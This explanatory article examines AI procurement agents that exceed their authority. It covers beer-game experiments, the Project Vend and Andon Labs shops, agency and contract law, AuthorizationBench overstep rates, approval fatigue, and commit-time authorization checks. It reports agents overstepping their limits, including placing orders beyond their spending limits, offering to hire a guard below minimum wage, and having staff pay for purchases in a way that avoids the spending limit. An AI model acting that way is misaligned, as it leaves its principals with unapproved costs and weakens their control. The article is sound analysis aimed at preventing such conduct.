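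Most of these causes also apply to agents. An agent can't follow a contract that nobody has given it. One of the pressures that Zhang and colleagues used in their tests was a proper route with more steps than the shortcut, and an instruction to find a fair price encourages an agent to shop around. But an agent has no personal ties to suppliers, and it can read the whole contract before every order, which a busy employee is unlikely to do.

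Agents also have to be corrected differently. An employee who gets an annoyed call from finance tends to remember it, but an agent will make the same purchase next month unless somebody changes its instructions, permissions or notes. A faster official process should help with both, and it may be the better remedy for agents, because an agent that can get a manager's answer in five minutes has less to gain from a workaround.

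### How language models order in a simulated supply chain

Even an agent with clear authority to buy can order badly. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this with the beer game, a classroom exercise used in business schools for decades. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order from the next company up. Holding a case costs 50 cents a week and owing one costs a dollar. Deliveries take about two weeks, the players can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

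When people play, they tend to panic at a small rise in demand. The retailer orders a few extra cases, the wholesaler takes this for a trend and orders even more, and the factory brews far too much. Supply chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect.

Long and colleagues gave all four roles to copies of the same language model. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week. The researchers ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each set-up. The variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the average cost.

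| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

A company would play this game only once, so it might get the $3,927 result or the $8,644 one. The best untrained model was also by far the most consistent, but its worst game still cost nearly twice its average.

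To find out where the variation came from, Long and colleagues divided it into two parts. If *q* is an order and *D* is the sequence of customer demand, then

Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)].

The first part is the variation that comes from demand itself. The second is how much the agents' orders differ from one game to the next when demand is the same. The researchers then ran games in which customers bought exactly four cases every week, which removes the first part. Orders still varied, modestly at the retailer and more further up the chain, and the differences tended to grow over the weeks. Since demand was constant, the agents must have created this variation themselves.

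A simplified mathematical model in the paper gives a sense of how fast such swings can grow. The smallest possible variance caused by one agent's random decisions is multiplied at each step up the chain by

Γ = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*² / (2 − *λ*),

where *θ* is the number of weeks of demand that the stock target covers and *λ* is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. With *θ* = 3 and *λ* = 0.2, Γ is 2.6, so after three steps the minimum is about 18 times as high. Long and colleagues don't claim that language models follow this formula. It shows that a little inconsistency in one company's orders can become a serious problem for its supplier's supplier.

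The variation remained when Long and colleagues asked the model for the same order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer. They attribute this to systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and failing to account for goods already on the way. A perfectly consistent error would make every game go wrong in the same way, so some randomness must remain after the voting and then grow as each week's order changes the stock on which the agents base their next orders. This gives the distributor a reason not to accept an agent's check of its own order in place of somebody else's approval.

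Training worked much better. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games and made it more likely to repeat decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. Afterwards, no player ordered 100 cases or more in any week (customers never wanted more than eight). But this training combined experience from all four roles in one shared model. When they trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone, the results were worse than with no training. A real distributor could most easily copy this second version, because it can see its own costs but rarely its supplier's.

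A spending limit was cheaper and nearly as good at preventing disasters. Capping the agents' total spending at twice total customer demand cut the untrained Qwen model's average cost by 22%, its highest cost by 45%, and the variation in cost from 26% to 12%. Unlike the distributor's limit on each purchase order, the cap applied to the whole game, so an agent couldn't get round it by splitting an order. But setting the cap required knowing total demand in advance. Long and colleagues acknowledge that real demand is uncertain, and that a cap set too low would stop an agent from responding to a genuine surge.

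### The more optimistic account

*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues from the same Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech group, gave a more optimistic account of the game. It reported that agents running on Llama 4 Maverick cut costs by up to 67% compared with more than 100 Georgia Tech students, and concluded that world-class supply chain management was becoming "a plug-and-play capability". The 2026 paper expands that article, so it isn't an independent check on the earlier results. It raises the best saving to 80%, with a small Qwen model, and adds most of the evidence about unreliability.

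The comparison with students is weaker than those percentages suggest. In the 20-week games, the student teams' average cost was $3,207, against $2,142 for GPT-5 mini without any help. But a few teams with very high costs pulled the student average up. The median team's cost was $1,735, and seven of the 11 teams counted did better than GPT-5 mini's average. The best AI set-ups still compare well with the students. With a budget and shared demand data, the small Qwen model averaged $652, less than any team.

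Both accounts report that telling agents their inventory position or what goods were on the way helped little and often made the swings worse. This is surprising because an agent would seem to need to know what is already on order, and the earlier article reports that newer models often used the textbook method of ordering up to a target level. Showing the distributor's agent that 300 pumps are on the late truck may therefore not be enough to stop it from buying 130 more.

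The game can't show what an agent does when its authority is unclear, because every order is permitted and the agent has nobody to ask. The models tested are also small or no longer current. The game is better evidence about the quantities that agents choose, and its results give a company good reason to test the same purchase many times before trusting an agent's average order quantity.

### Project Vend and its successors

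AI agents have made stranger purchases in real shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about a month in 2025 when the company let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shelves. The agent chose the products, prices and quantities. According to its instructions, it had room for about 30 of each product and shouldn't make orders "excessively larger than this".

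One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others followed. The agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and began selling them for less than it had paid, which caused the sharpest drop in the shop's value. The agent probably made a mistake rather than exceeding its authority, since its job was to stock popular products and customers were asking for cubes. A rule against selling below cost would have prevented more of the loss than a clearer rule about authority.

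Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including one that showed what the shop had paid for each item. Anthropic still gave the agent no means of payment, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making the agent follow a procedure of researching the price and delivery time before answering a request. Its quotes were higher and took longer, but they were more realistic.

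Anthropic also tried a form of separation of duties by putting a second agent in charge as chief executive. This agent turned down more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model. The requests were about refunds and credits rather than purchases, but a company that has one agent approve another's orders should expect similar results.

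Both agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the January price of 400 pounds of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The onions were worth $260, so no sensible spending limit would have blocked the deal, just as the distributor's limit can't block an order for a pump without a warranty. The shopkeeper did overstep when it offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge. It had no authority to hire anyone, and $10 was below California's minimum wage.

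Andon Labs has since opened businesses in which agents have more freedom to buy. An agent called Luna runs one of them, a San Francisco shop named Andon Market. The main problem is over-ordering, as reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes candles of every size and smell beside two boxes of an imitation Connect Four. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice, Luna reports approving stock orders itself and asking its "Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties. None of these would lead Luna to ask the Board about an order for too many candles if it thought the shop needed them.

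Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had the same problem on a larger scale. The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and handles hiring and stock while people make the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Staff told a visitor that over-ordering keeps happening, and Business Today (2026) mentions a delivery of 3,000 nitrile gloves.

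Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited amount of text that the model can consider at once. Newser quotes her as saying that Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past" once the record no longer fits. That plausibly explains the gloves, but not the eggs, which were a mistake the first time. The distributor can deal with forgetting by having its purchasing software check for open orders before it accepts a new one.

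These anecdotes come from experiments whose operators welcome publicity, and nobody has published how many of Mona's orders were sensible. But a barista told AFP, in an article published by Nova News as *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, that Mona regularly asks him to pay for purchases with his own money. That should worry an accounts department, because such a purchase needs no requisition or purchase order and doesn't count against the agent's spending limit, and the company may not learn of it until the barista asks to be reimbursed.

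## Whether the company is bound by what its agent did

Suppose the procurement agent sends the order on Tuesday morning without asking anyone. The valve supplier confirms it within minutes and loads the pumps that afternoon. Early on Wednesday, the distributor's warehouse staff sign for all 130. When the invoice for $27,300 arrives, the finance manager refuses to pay. She tells the supplier that the software had no permission to place the order, because the total was over its $25,000 limit and nobody had approved the supplier for pumps.

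To the supplier, this looked like any other order. It came from the account the distributor uses to buy valves, it had an order number in the usual format, and the distributor had paid for earlier orders sent the same way. The supplier didn't know about a limit, and it may not have known that software placed the order.

### Actual and apparent authority

Courts have long dealt with employees who make unauthorized purchases, and the same rules would apply if a clerk with the same limit had sent this order. Under agency law, she has actual authority to do whatever she reasonably believes the distributor wants, based on what it has told or shown her. This can go beyond her exact instructions, so a clerk whose job is to buy pumps can presumably arrange their delivery too. But if she knows that the limit includes freight, she has no actual authority to spend $27,300.

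The distributor may have to pay anyway, because the clerk may have apparent authority. She has it if the supplier reasonably believes she is allowed to place the order, and that belief comes from something the distributor did, such as giving her a purchasing account or paying for her earlier orders without complaint. She can't create it just by claiming to have permission. The rule puts the loss on the company that was better placed to prevent it. The distributor could have told its suppliers about the limit on her authority, while without this rule the supplier would have to ask every customer for proof of authority before shipping anything.

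An internal limit can therefore restrict what the clerk may do and still leave the company bound if she exceeds it. Whether the company is bound depends on what the supplier knew or should have noticed.

| What the supplier sees | Likely result under general US rules |
|---|---|
| A normal order from the usual account | The distributor owes the price |
| The same order, after the distributor has written to suppliers that a manager must sign any order over $25,000 | The distributor can probably refuse the pumps if no manager signed |
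| An order for 13,000 pumps from a customer that usually spends $8,000 | The supplier should have asked, so the distributor has a good defence |
| An order from an email address the distributor has never used | The supplier has to show that the order came from the distributor |

The unlisted carrier that offered to take the stranded load would have a weaker case than the valve supplier, because it has never dealt with the distributor. But if the transportation agent hired it through the distributor's load board account, the carrier could reasonably assume that whoever used the account was allowed to book trucks.

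A company can also approve an unauthorized order after the fact, which lawyers call ratification. If the finance manager learns on Wednesday morning what the agent did and still lets the warehouse send the pumps to the hospital group, she will struggle to argue that the distributor never agreed to buy them. To preserve that argument, she would have to reject the pumps promptly and leave them on the dock while the hospitals go short.

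If she does that and a court later finds there was a contract, the distributor won't necessarily owe the full price. A seller whose customer wrongly refuses the goods can usually resell them and claim the difference. If the supplier resold the pumps for $165 each, it would recover $21,450 and could claim the remaining $5,850, plus the cost of collecting the pumps.

### Why software is not a legal agent

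In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else and owes them duties such as loyalty. Software can't agree to anything or owe duties, and it has no money to pay a judgment. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that judges often consult, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

A court could therefore treat the pump order in two ways. It could apply the rules for human agents and ask whether the supplier reasonably believed that the software had permission. Or it could treat the software as a tool, which would make the order the distributor's own, as if the finance manager had typed it herself. For an ordinary-looking order, the distributor would have to pay under either approach, but the first requires the supplier to prove that its belief was reasonable, while the second requires the distributor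 to prove an excuse, such as mistake.

### What US statutes settle

US legislation takes the second approach. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for the states, written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review. Despite the name, the drafters' comments describe such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

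Section 14 of the Act comes close to describing the pump order. It lets two companies' systems form a contract even if nobody at either company knew what the systems were doing. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* enacts the same rule in that state. The drafters explain that the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. The finance manager therefore can't avoid the contract merely by pointing out that no person at the distributor decided to buy pumps.

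She has a better argument under Section 9, which governs whose act an electronic order is. In one of the drafters' examples, a company's computer issues a purchase order after it receives stock information "within particular parameters". The distributor's lawyer could reply that a $27,300 order was outside the parameters. The drafters also assumed that software can only do what somebody programmed it to do, which isn't true of a language model. However, they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that act autonomously, and they expected courts to read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. The supplier probably has the stronger case, but it depends on how a judge would apply a text from 1999.

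The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 leaves a similar gap. It protects contracts made by electronic agents as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but, as TinyFish observes, it doesn't explain what makes an action attributable. The version in the U.S. Code (2011) also preserves other rules about the parties' rights and obligations, except requirements that a contract be on paper. Under US law, then, automation alone doesn't invalidate a contract, but these statutes leave the question of what happens when an automated system exceeds its instructions to older law.

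That older law includes the law of mistake, which doesn't help the distributor much. A company that makes a mistake on its own can usually cancel only if it didn't bear the risk of that mistake and the other side had reason to know about it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. The Act gives special protection to a person who mistypes an order while dealing with a machine, but not to a company whose own software makes a mistake. The agent also bought the 130 pumps it set out to buy, and mistake law is better suited to a plain error, such as ordering 1,300, than to an agent exceeding its authority.

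The Act rewards companies that agree in advance on a way to catch errors. If an order for 100 items becomes an order for 1,000 in transmission, and only the buyer followed an agreed checking procedure that would have caught the change, the buyer can avoid the order. The drafters count a confirming phone call as such a procedure. A call about any order over $20,000 would take the distributor and its supplier a few minutes, and in this case a person would have learned about the pumps before they were on a truck.

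### Two rulings on automated systems

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after booking. Another page of the site had the correct policy. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It also saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the website against another.

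The valve supplier could make a similar point about a limit that appears nowhere in the order. But the tribunal in *Moffatt* ruled on a careless statement to a consumer, not on whether software can commit a company to a purchase. It handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts, even in Canada.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a decision of Singapore's highest court, is closer to the pump order. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2017 a fault in its systems cut off its market data, and its customers bought ether from the trading firm B2C2 in automated trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades had been an obvious mistake.

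B2C2 won. Its programs always gave the same output for the same input, so most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew and believed when he wrote them. He had included the extreme price as a fallback for times when market data was missing, and he didn't know that anyone would trade at it by mistake. One judge dissented and would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the prices.

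This reasoning is hard to apply to a language model. Nobody at the distributor or its software vendor had a belief about buying 130 pumps from a valve supplier. If a court looked at what the manager had in mind when she set up the agent, it would find that she had told it to keep pumps in stock and hadn't thought through the scope of its limit. The dissenting judge's approach would be easier to use and would favour the supplier, because an honest person who saw this order would have thought it normal.

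### What depends on the country

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. The guide published with the text (UNCITRAL, 2025) treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality, as the US drafters' comments do. It also expressly covers systems that don't behave in a fixed way.

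Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to decide whose action an automated one was. If they haven't, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under Article 8, that person can sometimes disown the action. The other party can't rely on it if two conditions are both met:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action, and
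- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

The distributor would probably fail on both. It gave its agent a purchasing login, a budget and an instruction to keep pumps in stock, so a rush order for pumps was foreseeable, and the supplier had no reason to suspect a problem. The order for 13,000 pumps would be different, because it would cost $2.34 million before freight, and a supplier that received it without warning should wonder whether the customer meant it.

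The first condition may also become harder to meet over time. It depends on what a reasonable user would have expected, and anyone who has read that agents overstepped in about a fifth of AuthorizationBench's runs can hardly call an overstep unforeseeable, though a particular purchase can still be a surprise.

Article 8 is optional, so two countries could both enact the Model Law and still give the distributor different answers. Some of those who prepared the Model Law thought that existing contract law already dealt with unexpected actions and that a separate rule might interfere with that law. The European Union hasn't settled on an approach. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to adopt parts of the Model Law or to publish recommendations and voluntary contract terms, with an outside study due in 2026.

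Companies can settle much of this by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for this purpose, written in a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The institute has not yet approved the draft. The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and who pays for the pumps could depend on which one the contract uses.

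| An outcome is unexpected if it | The $27,300 order |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract between the companies | Unexpected only if that contract includes the $25,000 limit |
| Is not one the parties could reasonably expect from such a system | Probably not unexpected |
| Departs from the limits or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract | Perhaps unexpected, if the limit includes freight |

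The third definition favors buyers because a limit the supplier has never seen could be enforced against the supplier, so a supplier should consider that version carefully before signing. The draft also requires each company to guarantee that its system's settings match the limits in the contract. A distributor that agreed to a $25,000 limit but forgot to enter it in the software would be in breach.

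### What officials and lawyers expect

On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to describing AI agents as beings with wills of their own. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he argued, nobody asks what to do about the tool. CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* interpreted him to mean that developers who instruct agents would be liable for harm. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him as also saying that the man who wielded the hammer should suffer the consequences. By that reasoning, the distributor would bear the consequences in the pump case, because it used the agent and the vendor only made it.

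Ferguson also said that audit trails in many recent incidents showed the agents doing what people had told them to do. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points to an exception at PocketOS, where the agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had. He also stresses that Ferguson's remarks are not law. They concern harm to consumers and the public and don't decide whether one company owes another for pumps. Still, they suggest that the FTC will have little sympathy for a company that says its software acted alone.

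Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced. This is his reading of Ferguson's speech, not an FTC rule. He also reports US Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who warned that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents because the laws require a person to have accessed a computer intentionally. If the transportation agent used the former employee's login to the carrier's portal, the distributor might not have committed a crime, although the carrier could have other claims against it. Under contract law, however, a company can owe money for an order that nobody there intended.

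### Recovering the loss from the software vendor

Once the distributor has paid the supplier, it may want to recover the money from the company that sold it the agent. Foley & Lardner warn that standard AI contracts typically cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer has paid, often a year's subscription. Many also exclude consequential damages, which are indirect losses from a failure.

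Suppose the distributor pays $10,000 a year for its procurement agent. The order cost it $3,900 in urgent freight and the $7,200 rebate from its regular pump manufacturer, or $11,100 in total. The cap would limit its claim to $10,000, and the exclusion could reduce that to nothing. Foley & Lardner lists rush freight and excess stock among the losses the exclusion may cover, and the vendor would surely argue that a lost rebate is indirect too. The firm advises customers to negotiate higher caps and exceptions to the exclusion. It doesn't say how many contracts have such terms, and it earns fees from negotiating them, but a customer can easily check its own contract.

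The distributor would also have to prove that the vendor caused the loss. An agent's bad decision can come from the model, the data, the system's configuration or a lack of supervision, and different companies may be responsible for each. The vendor would argue that the agent followed its instructions to keep pumps in stock and stayed within its limit, which didn't mention freight. Unclear authority therefore gives the vendor a defence without excusing the distributor from paying the supplier.

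A log of the agent's decisions would help settle this argument. It could show, for example, whether the agent ignored the limit or left freight out of the total. Foley & Lardner recommend that the contract give the customer access to these logs and require the vendor to cooperate with audits. They also recommend an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to cover claims from outsiders. That would help if the valve supplier sued, but it might not cover the distributor's own losses, such as the rebate.

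National Law Review adds that customers should ask whether the vendor can replace the model or add features during the contract. Rates of overstepping varied widely between models in AuthorizationBench, so a distributor could test its agent carefully in March and have one that oversteps more often in June without having changed anything itself. The article also argues that a vendor shouldn't be able to advertise its agent as ready for business and then disclaim responsibility for unauthorized actions.

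Vendors can reasonably reply that a company charging $10,000 a year can't insure every purchase its customers' agents might make, especially when the customers write the instructions. A fair division might make the vendor responsible for limits it promised its software would enforce, and the customer responsible for everything it didn't specify. If the vendor had promised to block any order over $25,000 including freight, the distributor would have a simple claim for breach. Foley & Lardner's advice to write the agent's limits into the vendor contract is therefore useful, even though the valve supplier would never see that contract.

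### Several legal systems and smaller suppliers

The pump order stayed within one country, but *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Lu Zhang, 2026), an article in the Institute for Supply Management's magazine, describes a single AI-triggered purchase that involves a US buyer's system, a supplier under European law, an Asian logistics company and a payment that settles somewhere else. The companies might disagree about which country's law applies before they reach the question of authority. The UN convention on international sales of goods doesn't resolve that disagreement, because it covers offers and acceptance but leaves an agent's authority to national law.

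Companies can reduce uncertainty about which country's law applies by naming one in their contract. But a clause between the buyer and the supplier doesn't bind the logistics company, and an agent that finds a new supplier may accept whatever law that supplier's standard terms specify.

Lu Zhang also gives a hypothetical dispute that resembles the distributor's. During a price spike, a buyer's system places orders slightly above the usual price but within its programmed tolerance, and the invoices fall 12% outside the expected range. The supplier insists that the orders were valid, but the buyer's purchasing staff say the system had no authority to buy at those prices. Zhang argues that the late payments and uncertainty from such disputes hurt smaller suppliers most, because they lack a large company's compliance staff and the leverage to renegotiate terms. She offers no data for this claim,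 though it is plausible.

If the valve supplier is a firm of ten people, an unpaid invoice for $27,300 could equal most of its monthly payroll. A lawsuit might cost as much as the invoice and take a year. The distributor could offer $20,000 to settle, and the supplier might accept even if its lawyer was confident of winning. The supplier could then protect itself by asking the distributor to confirm every order by phone or pay in advance, which would slow down the next rush order.

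## When the agent should ask, and how long an approval lasts

If the agent had phoned the general manager before sending the order, the dispute with the valve supplier would not have happened. But an agent that calls about every step saves nobody any work, and a busy manager will soon stop listening properly. The distributor needs a way to tell which questions are worth the general manager's time.

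### The cost of asking and the cost of a mistake

Say the valve supplier charges 20% of the price of the goods to cancel an order. If the agent ordered the $23,400 of pumps and the manager didn't want them, the distributor would lose $4,680. Asking first costs $215, which covers $15 for a quarter of an hour of the manager's time and $200 for the supplier to hold the pumps while she decides.

The agent should ask if

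*pL* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the manager would refuse, *L* is the loss if the agent goes ahead anyway, and *c* is the cost of asking. At a 10% chance of refusal, the expected loss is $468, so the agent should ask. At 4% it is $187, and the agent should act. The two costs are equal at about 4.6%.

When the agent should ask depends on how easily the distributor can undo the action. Once the pumps are on the road, the distributor would lose the $3,900 of urgent freight as well as the fee, so the agent should ask at anything above 2.5%. Requesting an insurance certificate costs nothing to undo, so the agent should request one without asking.

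Estimating *p* is the hard part. In 50 earlier purchases, a 4% refusal rate would produce two refusals on average and a 10% rate would produce five, so three refusals could easily come from either rate. The distributor should set a rough figure for each type of action rather than leave the estimate to the agent, because an agent that has misread its instructions will probably underestimate the chance that it has. For situations like those in AuthorizationBench, the overall overstep rate of 19.2% is a reasonable starting point. It gives an expected loss of about $900, well above the cost of a question.

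### Oversteps that cost nothing

The rule covers only financial losses, but Zhang and colleagues argue that even when an agent oversteps harmlessly, the principal loses some control over what happens in her name and may have to answer for it. If the valve supplier allowed free cancellation, *L* would be zero and the rule would never require the agent to ask, even if the manager had told it that she alone chooses new suppliers, an instruction she would expect a clerk to follow.

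This is a good objection to an agent that uses the rule to give itself authority, but a much weaker one to a manager who uses it to decide how much to delegate. If she tells the agent to order without asking whenever the expected loss is under $215, she has authorized it to place an order with a 4% chance of refusal. If she has kept a decision for herself, the agent should bring it to her whatever the expected loss. So if the $25,000 limit includes freight, the agent has to ask about this order even at a 1% chance of refusal.

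The rule can also rank requests waiting for the same manager. She should probably see the one with the largest expected loss first, unless another is about to expire.

### Agents that asked first

Agents in AuthorizationBench could message a simulated user at any time. They did so before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash asked least often, in 8.3%. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked first and 21.6% of the other runs. The rate was lower in runs where the agent asked for every model setting and every harness. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of an overstep were 40% lower in these runs (95% confidence interval 25% to 52%), after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

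That is an association, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mostly in tasks where the limit was easy to notice and they would have respected it anyway. The adjustment accounts for a task's subject area but not for how obvious its limit was. If agents instead asked mainly when a task was confusing, the comparison would understate how useful asking is. An experiment that instructed a random half of the agents to ask would give a clearer answer.

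The simulated user was also an unusually good manager, because it always replied, knew which actions were forbidden, and refused them every time an agent proposed one. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone treats the difference as a benefit of asking. About one in seven of the runs where the agent asked still contained an overstep, so an agent that asks a sensible question about freight may still change the delivery address without permission.

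### Approving without reading

Managers get tired of answering permission requests. The best current figures come from software development, where coding agents ask permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from the company's coding agent. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But 62% of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

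Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where one permission request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also making a case for a product, and published the results to explain why an automated check would replace most permission requests by default. It reports that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from tired people, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue". Mondaq reports that Rob Price,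 co-founder of the agent company Futuria, described the same habit at a London conference in September 2026, saying that people who supervise AI skip alerts and rubber-stamp what it produces.

The asking rule assumed that the manager would stop every order she didn't want. If inattention means she stops only a share *r* of them, asking prevents an expected loss of *rpL*. With *r* at 13.6% and a 10% chance that the order is unwanted, that comes to $64, less than the $215 cost of asking. A purchase order for $27,300 probably gets more attention than a line of code, so the true *r* should be higher. But a manager who has already approved 50 reorders of hose clips that morning may not look closely at the next one.

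The agent should still ask for approval, but less often and with questions that are easier to judge. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of its agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but a whole plan is also easier to judge than one step of it. The procurement agent could send the manager a single message with the supplier, the quantity, the full cost of $27,300, the reason for the purchase and the other options, such as the $4,200 truck. That would be more useful than separate requests to contact the supplier, accept the price and book the freight.

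An automated check can take over some routine approvals. Anthropic's check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks one, the agent usually finds a safer approach or asks, and after three blocks in a row the software goes back to asking a person about each step. This suits commands that look dangerous to anyone who reads them, but an order for 130 pumps looks normal. Whether the order is a mistake depends on what the manager wants and where the truck is, and the check doesn't have that information unless somebody gives it access.

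### What OpenAI tells its models to do

Developers also try to train models to ask at the right moments. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent and its user to share a clear understanding of what the agent may do. This should cover the goals it may pursue, the money, time and data it may use, and when it must stop for approval. The agent must stay within those limits even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's best interest. If it can't finish the task within them, it should tell the user and request wider permission.

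When the user's intention is unclear, the instructions depend on the stakes. The agent may make a safe guess and state its assumptions, but where it can act in the world, it should keep the expected irreversible losses from a misunderstanding low. This is close to the asking rule but gives more weight to irreversible losses. OpenAI also warns against limits so narrow that users have to confirm trivial steps, because they then get used to confirming everything.

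In one of the document's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent lists the dates, a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour deadline and its assumption that she prefers non-stop flights. It then asks whether the list is right, so that one question covers a dozen later steps.

This guidance would help with several of the distributor's problems. For example, an email from the wholesaler's buyer reaches the agent through a tool, and by default OpenAI gives text from tools no authority, however reasonable it sounds. Other gaps are harder to close. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in missing details themselves while controlling the side effects. An agent could treat whether its limit includes freight as one of those details and decide without asking.

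The document sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol's overstep rate of 13.5% in OpenAI's own harness is consistent with that. A company that relies on this guidance alone can still expect some purchases that nobody approved.

### A yes at ten and an order at two

Even a manager's careful answer can go out of date. Suppose that on a different Tuesday the carrier still doesn't know where the truck is. At 10:00 the general manager approves the purchase, including freight, because the truck seems lost. The agent spends the next few hours getting the supplier to confirm the warranty. At 13:00 the carrier finds the truck. Only the tracker had failed, and the truck will arrive that evening. At 14:00 the agent sends the order, relying on the 10:00 approval even though the truck is no longer missing.

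The distributor has 620 pumps, including those on the truck, to fill orders for 450, so it didn't need to buy more. It can pay $4,680 to cancel the purchase, or keep the pumps and pay the $3,900 freight bill.

The usual checks would all pass, because the approval is genuine, the supplier and the amount match it, and nobody has withdrawn it. The manager may not have heard about the truck, or she may assume somebody told the agent. A human buyer who had heard the news would have called her before ordering. By then the chance she would refuse might be 90%, making the expected loss $4,212.

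An expiry time helps only by luck. An approval that lasted two hours would have lapsed at noon, and the agent would have had to ask again after the truck turned up. But if the truck had stayed missing, the manager would have had to approve the same purchase twice, which adds to the requests she is tempted to approve without reading. An approval that lasted until 17:00 would have let the order go out. The approval should end when the reason for it ends, rather than at a set time.

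### Checking the approval when the order goes out

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a method called commit-time authorization. The commit is the last moment when the system can hold an action back. For a purchase, that is when the order leaves for the supplier. Five conditions must be met at that moment.

| Condition | For the pump order |
|---|---|
| Somebody has approved this exact action and not withdrawn the approval | The manager's approval at 10:00 still stands |
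| The facts behind the approval are still true | The truck is still missing |
| Any earlier steps are complete | The supplier has confirmed the warranty |
| The action matches what the person approved | Same supplier, 130 pumps, $27,300, same delivery address |
| The agent may still act by this route | Nobody has suspended its purchasing account |

The check works in steps:

1. The agent submits the exact order and names the approval, or approvals, that it relies on. It can't write or change the evidence itself.
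2. Trusted software collects a signed statement of each fact from the system responsible for it, such as the tracking system for the truck.
3. A program called CommitGate looks for one approval that meets every condition.
4. The purchasing system repeats the check in the same operation that sends the order, so that nothing can change between the two.
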